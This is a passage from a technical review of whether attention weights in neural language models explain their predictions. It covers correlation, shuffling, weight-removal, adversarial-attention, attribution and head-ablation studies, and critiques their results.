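| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions about made-up stories (bAbI) | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

SNLI is among the better results for attention, but even there, attention and leave-one-out ranked more than a quarter of the word pairs in opposite orders. The last column comes from networks in which each vector depends only on its own word. Attention agreed with gradients much better in those networks, which suggests that the recurrent encoder causes much of the mismatch.

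Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their more or less random ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but note that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. Those two measures generally agreed considerably better with each other than with attention. SNLI was the one exception in the comparison based on leave-one-out importance.

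Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, "waste" had the largest weight, but shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling also had little effect on many texts in other datasets, even when one word had a very large weight. The clearest exception was hospital summaries that the network labeled as diabetic, where shuffling changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

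Finally, they searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. If $\alpha$ and $y$ are the original weights and output, and $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde y$ the new ones, the search for a single alternative amounts to

$$\text{maximize } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{while} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification, so the probability of a label could change by at most one percentage point. The search often found weights whose distance from the original ones was close to the maximum. For the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. "Waste" and "was" can't both be the word responsible, so Jain and Wallace conclude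 that highlighting either one is misleading.

Some alternative attention patterns that leave the answer unchanged are less surprising than others. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reprints an example in which the story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. The search for an alternative pattern moved the attention from the second "garden" to the first, and the answer stayed the same, as one would expect when both positions hold the answer.

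### Why very different weights can give the same output

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a network reads "a complete waste" and the encoder produces three similar hidden states, because each already carries information about the whole phrase:

| | Hidden state | Original weights | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1.9, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| complete | (2.0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
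| waste | (2.1, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | | (2.07, 0.19) | (1.93, 0.19) |

Let the probability of a positive review be $1/(1 + e^{2x_1 - x_2})$, where $(x_1, x_2)$ is the weighted average. The original weights give 0.019 and the altered ones 0.025. Attention has moved from "waste" to "a", but the prediction has changed by only 0.006, which is within Jain and Wallace's limit.

Now suppose the network has no recurrent encoder, so that "a" is (0, 0.2) and "complete" is (0.1, 0.1), while "waste" stays the same. The original weights then give 0.04 and the altered ones give 0.44. The same change in weights now affects the output because the vectors differ from one another. Mohankumar and colleagues explain the harmless shuffles the same way, citing the similarity they measured between LSTM hidden states.

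In the first version, the original map correctly shows that most of the average came from the state at "waste", but it is a mistake to infer from this that the network needed that state.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test for attention. They asked whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the last layer, and did not examine how those states relate to the original words. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. Most of the single-weight results they report come from hierarchical networks, which apply attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences.

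In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith set one weight in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Rescaling kept the weighted average from shrinking in a way that never occurred in training. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near ties. However, the difference between the two effects was often close to zero, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label.

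Repetition in the text may be one reason. If several sentences of a question are about sport, the network can lose any one of them and still choose the right topic.

Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one by one, largest first, until the model's label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Ranking by attention did better than a random order but often much worse than ranking by gradient. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In some models that applied attention directly to all the words, the label often stayed the same until nearly every weight was removed, so no short list of highlighted words could have explained it.

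The encoder also made a large difference here. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes in at most two neighbors on each side, labels changed after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. With no encoder, they changed after even fewer, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. However, among the networks with a single attention layer, those without an encoder were 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

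Checking whether the output label changes is sensible when there are five or ten labels, but Serrano and Smith note that this measure would be too coarse for translation, where almost any change to the network might alter the next word.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights for one text at a time, and no trained network had produced the new ones. A network's attention layer learns together with its other layers, so the network may be unable to compute the weights they inserted. A binary classifier also reduces a whole review, which averages 179 tokens in IMDB, to a single number that many different weightings can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation doesn't refute it.

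They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks with all the attention weights fixed at equal values. On the two news datasets, the F1 score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

They then trained the same network from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary when no one is searching for alternatives. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. For hospital summaries without diabetes, they varied widely, which makes the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. Any single map for those summaries is still no better a guide, because at best it describes its own network, and a retrained network with the same accuracy may need a different map.

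Another test used the LSTM's weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark useful words, they should help a network that can't get information about a word from its neighbors. The bottom row of the table uses weights from an alternative model, described below. All figures are F1 scores:

| Network | Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
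| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple | Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple | From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple | From the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are clearly not arbitrary. This result shows that the highlighted words are informative about the task, but not that the LSTM depends on them.

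To find alternatives that a real network could produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to copy the predictions of the first while attending differently. If $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original, the loss for each text is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference in output that Jain and Wallace limited to $\epsilon$. KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. One set of parameters now has to work for every text, which leaves much less freedom than searching separately for each one.

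Models can be trained to make similar predictions with very different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, though its weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the originals, not far below the maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention is fairly easy to manipulate on most of the datasets. But they consider Jain and Wallace's results considerably exaggerated, because the trained models had to change the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did to get equally far from the original attention.

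The simple network also performed poorly when guided by the alternative weights, except on the anemia data. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the alternative weights lack something the ordinary weights contain. This is probably because the alternative LSTM attends to uninformative words and relies on its encoder to carry the relevant information to those positions, which the simple network can't do. If so, the result supports both sides, because ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, but a network can predict equally well with its weight elsewhere.

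### One text, two texts and translation

These experiments mostly involved classifying a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, extended them to pairs of texts and to translation. They also separated two questions that the equal-weights test leaves mixed together. A network trained with equal weights shows whether the task needs attention. Giving equal weights to a network that learned with attention shows whether that particular network relies on its weights. The scores are percentages of correct answers, or BLEU for translation:

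| Task | Learned weights | Equal in training and testing | Equal only in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 |
| English–German captions (BLEU) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |
| English–German news (BLEU) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 |

The IMDB row qualifies Wiegreffe and Pinter's slogan. Attention is hardly necessary for this task, since training with equal weights lowers the score by only 0.8 points. But a network trained with attention loses 6.3 points when its attention weights are replaced, so it does use them, even though it could have learned to do almost as well without them.

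Performance drops far more on text-pair tasks and translation, but the drop on SNLI is partly due to the model's design. In the basic model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise, so the hypothesis can affect the label only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the hypothesis's influence. Each SNLI premise comes with one hypothesis for each label, so a network given only the premise should get about a third of the labels right, as this one did.

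Vashishth and colleagues also tested a version of Rocktäschel and colleagues' attention model, whose accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.9% when it was trained with equal weights. The original design passes the hypothesis LSTM's last state directly to the classifier, and hypothesis-only classifiers get about two thirds of SNLI labels right. With that path, training with equal weights should have lowered accuracy much less. The importance of attention in this test thus depends on the task and on which paths in the model bypass attention.

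Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to gating. When the input is a single text, a word's score depends only on its own hidden state and a fixed trained vector, so attention works like a gate that controls how much of each state passes through. They argue that such weights aren't attention and don't reflect the reasons for a prediction. That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison, because a gate still affects what reaches the output, and the IMDB network lost accuracy when its gates changed. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that these classifiers usually tolerate changes to their attention weights.

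They also had people judge whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant, using 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. On IMDB, the network was right in 91% of the examples with the original weights and 84% of those with shuffled weights, though most of the shuffled maps no longer made sense. On bAbI, it was right in 98% and 24%, respectively. Shuffling also substantially worsened the results of BERT and a translation transformer, including on tasks with a single input text. This shows that transformers depend on their attention weights, but disturbing whole layers at once can't show whether the darkest cell in one map marks the most important word.

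The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) found that most contributions to the debate rest on one or two tasks and use different architectures and definitions of explanation. The survey is more favorable about syntax, because some heads in BERT and GPT-2 link verbs to their objects or attend to particular parts of speech. Bibal and colleagues call this a global explanation, meaning that it describes the model's general behavior rather than a single decision. But a head's match with grammar does not show that the model's output depends on that head. The survey also reports that developers can train models so that their attention maps understate what the models use.

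### Input attribution as a replacement

In most of the debate, the implied goal was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why anyone would use attention for this, since input attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, are designed to do it. These methods generally follow the whole computation from the input word vectors to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in that computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words.

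They distinguish sensitivity from saliency. A gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would respond to a change. Multiplying it by the input gives a measure of what the input actually contributed:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

If $f = 3a + b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, the output is three times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but the whole value of 2 comes from $b$. In a real network, gradients can also shrink towards zero once the model is confident. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, such as vectors of zeros, to the actual input. Occlusion methods blank out one word at a time instead of using gradients.

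Attention is easy to extract, but Bastings and Filippova argue that gradients are too, since computing one takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also find it odd that researchers check attention against gradients instead of using the gradients directly. Bibal and colleagues reply that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations, though this argument is not evidence that the weights are faithful.

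The replacements also have problems, some of which Bastings and Filippova acknowledge. Blanking out a word can change the output simply because the resulting text is unlike anything in training. A list of scores also shows little about how words combine. Chaszczewicz recounts a well-known check on image classifiers, in which researchers trained networks on random labels or scrambled their parameters. Many attribution methods still produced sensible-looking maps, and only two of the methods tested fully passed.

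The methods also disagree with one another. In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods, and found little agreement, especially for a transformer and for pairs of texts. In two examples in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the average τ across methods was 0.01 and 0.05. Both papers conclude that rank correlation is a poor way to evaluate attention. If the reference methods disagree, a low correlation with one of them can't show that attention is at fault. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also reports disagreement, on a dataset about criminal reoffending, and discusses misreadings that come from the choice of baseline.

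This objection weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation test, the part of their work that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. It doesn't fully invalidate the test, because gradients and leave-one-out importance mostly agreed with each other in those LSTMs. Nor does it affect the experiments that removed or replaced weights, since they measure the effect on the output and need no reference ranking. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

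### Disabling attention heads

In a transformer, changing the attention in one layer changes the input to every later layer, which also changes the attention weights there. Researchers have therefore often tested whole heads instead of single weights. They set a head's output to zero, run the model again and measure the loss in performance.

The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes early studies of this kind. In these studies, most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little to the tasks tested. The heads with the largest average attention weights weren't always the most important. Researchers could remove some prominent heads with almost no effect, while some inconspicuous ones were critical. A striking pattern in a head's map is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on that head.

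A head may still matter even if removing it causes only a small loss, because another head may do the same job, as may have happened in Baan and colleagues' summarizer. If two heads both copy a name to the position where the model uses it, removing either one has little effect, but removing both would lose the name. Kadem and Zheng describe this redundancy as a general difficulty for tests that assume each part has a fixed importance.

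Testing heads in pairs would reveal some of them, but BERT's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and each pair needs its own run over the test data. Some researchers avoid these runs by using training to select which heads to switch off.

Setting a head's output to zero can also give the layers above an input unlike those they received in training. A common remedy is to replace the output with its average over many texts. This keeps the head's usual contribution and removes only what varies from one text to another, so the two methods can give different results for the same head. Neither method identifies which word in the head's attention map mattered, because both replace the head's entire output.

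### Redirecting attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya left the heads in place and pushed their attention towards chosen words. They studied GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In all four, average attention falls steeply with distance. A token 80 places back receives 92% less attention than a token five places back in GPT-2, 90% less in the smaller Llama and 82% less in OPT. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because the weights must add up to 1 over a growing number of tokens.

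Dangal and Shakya suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay information across a clause. Two experiments that changed the text gave this idea some support. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions with a neutral token worsened OPT's prediction of a later word more than replacing random content words did. The smaller Llama showed no such difference at any distance. Adding commas at likely clause boundaries worsened predictions less than adding random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, and the content words lowered it by 0.029. But the content words were added at random positions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the commas from the effect of their position.

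If function words help because of the attention they receive, more attention should help more. Dangal and Shakya added a number $\delta$ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

$$\alpha_{qj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(s_{qj} + B_j\big) \qquad B_j = \delta \text{ for function words, } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

They tried values of $\delta$ up to 2 and checked that the attention had moved. At $\delta = 2$, average attention at function-word positions rose by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller Llama (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). A bias of 2 multiplies a word's exponential by about 7.4, so attention could in principle have risen much more.

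The prediction failed in three of the four models and held only at short distances in the fourth. The effects are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements:

| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement (at most +0.33) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2 | Worse at every value of $\delta$, by up to 5.03 |
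| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +1.6 on average at 10–30 tokens, −0.3 at 40–90 |

In OPT, the overall effect was close to zero, with the largest gain 2.82 points at 15 tokens and the largest loss 1.53 points at 40. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but doesn't control it. They argue that function words matter because of the information in their hidden states. Inserting a comma adds another hidden state, whereas the bias only increases attention to existing ones.

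This is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment is weaker than its design suggests. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and they acknowledge that sinks or the softmax could have absorbed it at the longer distances where nothing improved. Two seeds are too few for firm conclusions about either Llama model. The paper reports effects as "degradation", which its formula bases on attention rather than predictions, so it is unclear how directly the table measures behavior. The intervention was also crude, because it pushed every head uniformly. When Cao and Wang instead restricted the attention of selected heads in BART to the right words, the summaries did improve.

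A last experiment tested whether the decline in attention predicts how well a model retrieves facts. Each text contained four similar facts about people with invented names, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. GPT-2 scored below that, between 10% and 17%. At a distance of 10 tokens, OPT scored 36.0% and the smaller Llama 35.5%, but at 80 tokens OPT reached 84.0% and Llama 58.5%.

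In Dangal and Shakya's figures, attention falls off less in OPT than in Llama, and OPT retrieves distant facts better, while GPT-2 has the steepest decline and the lowest scores. The decline in attention would predict this pattern, although they describe this gap between models as the opposite of what it would predict. Both of the better models did improve with distance while their average attention fell, which counts against attention as a predictor of retrieval. But the facts were also farther apart in the longer texts, which may have made them easier to tell apart.
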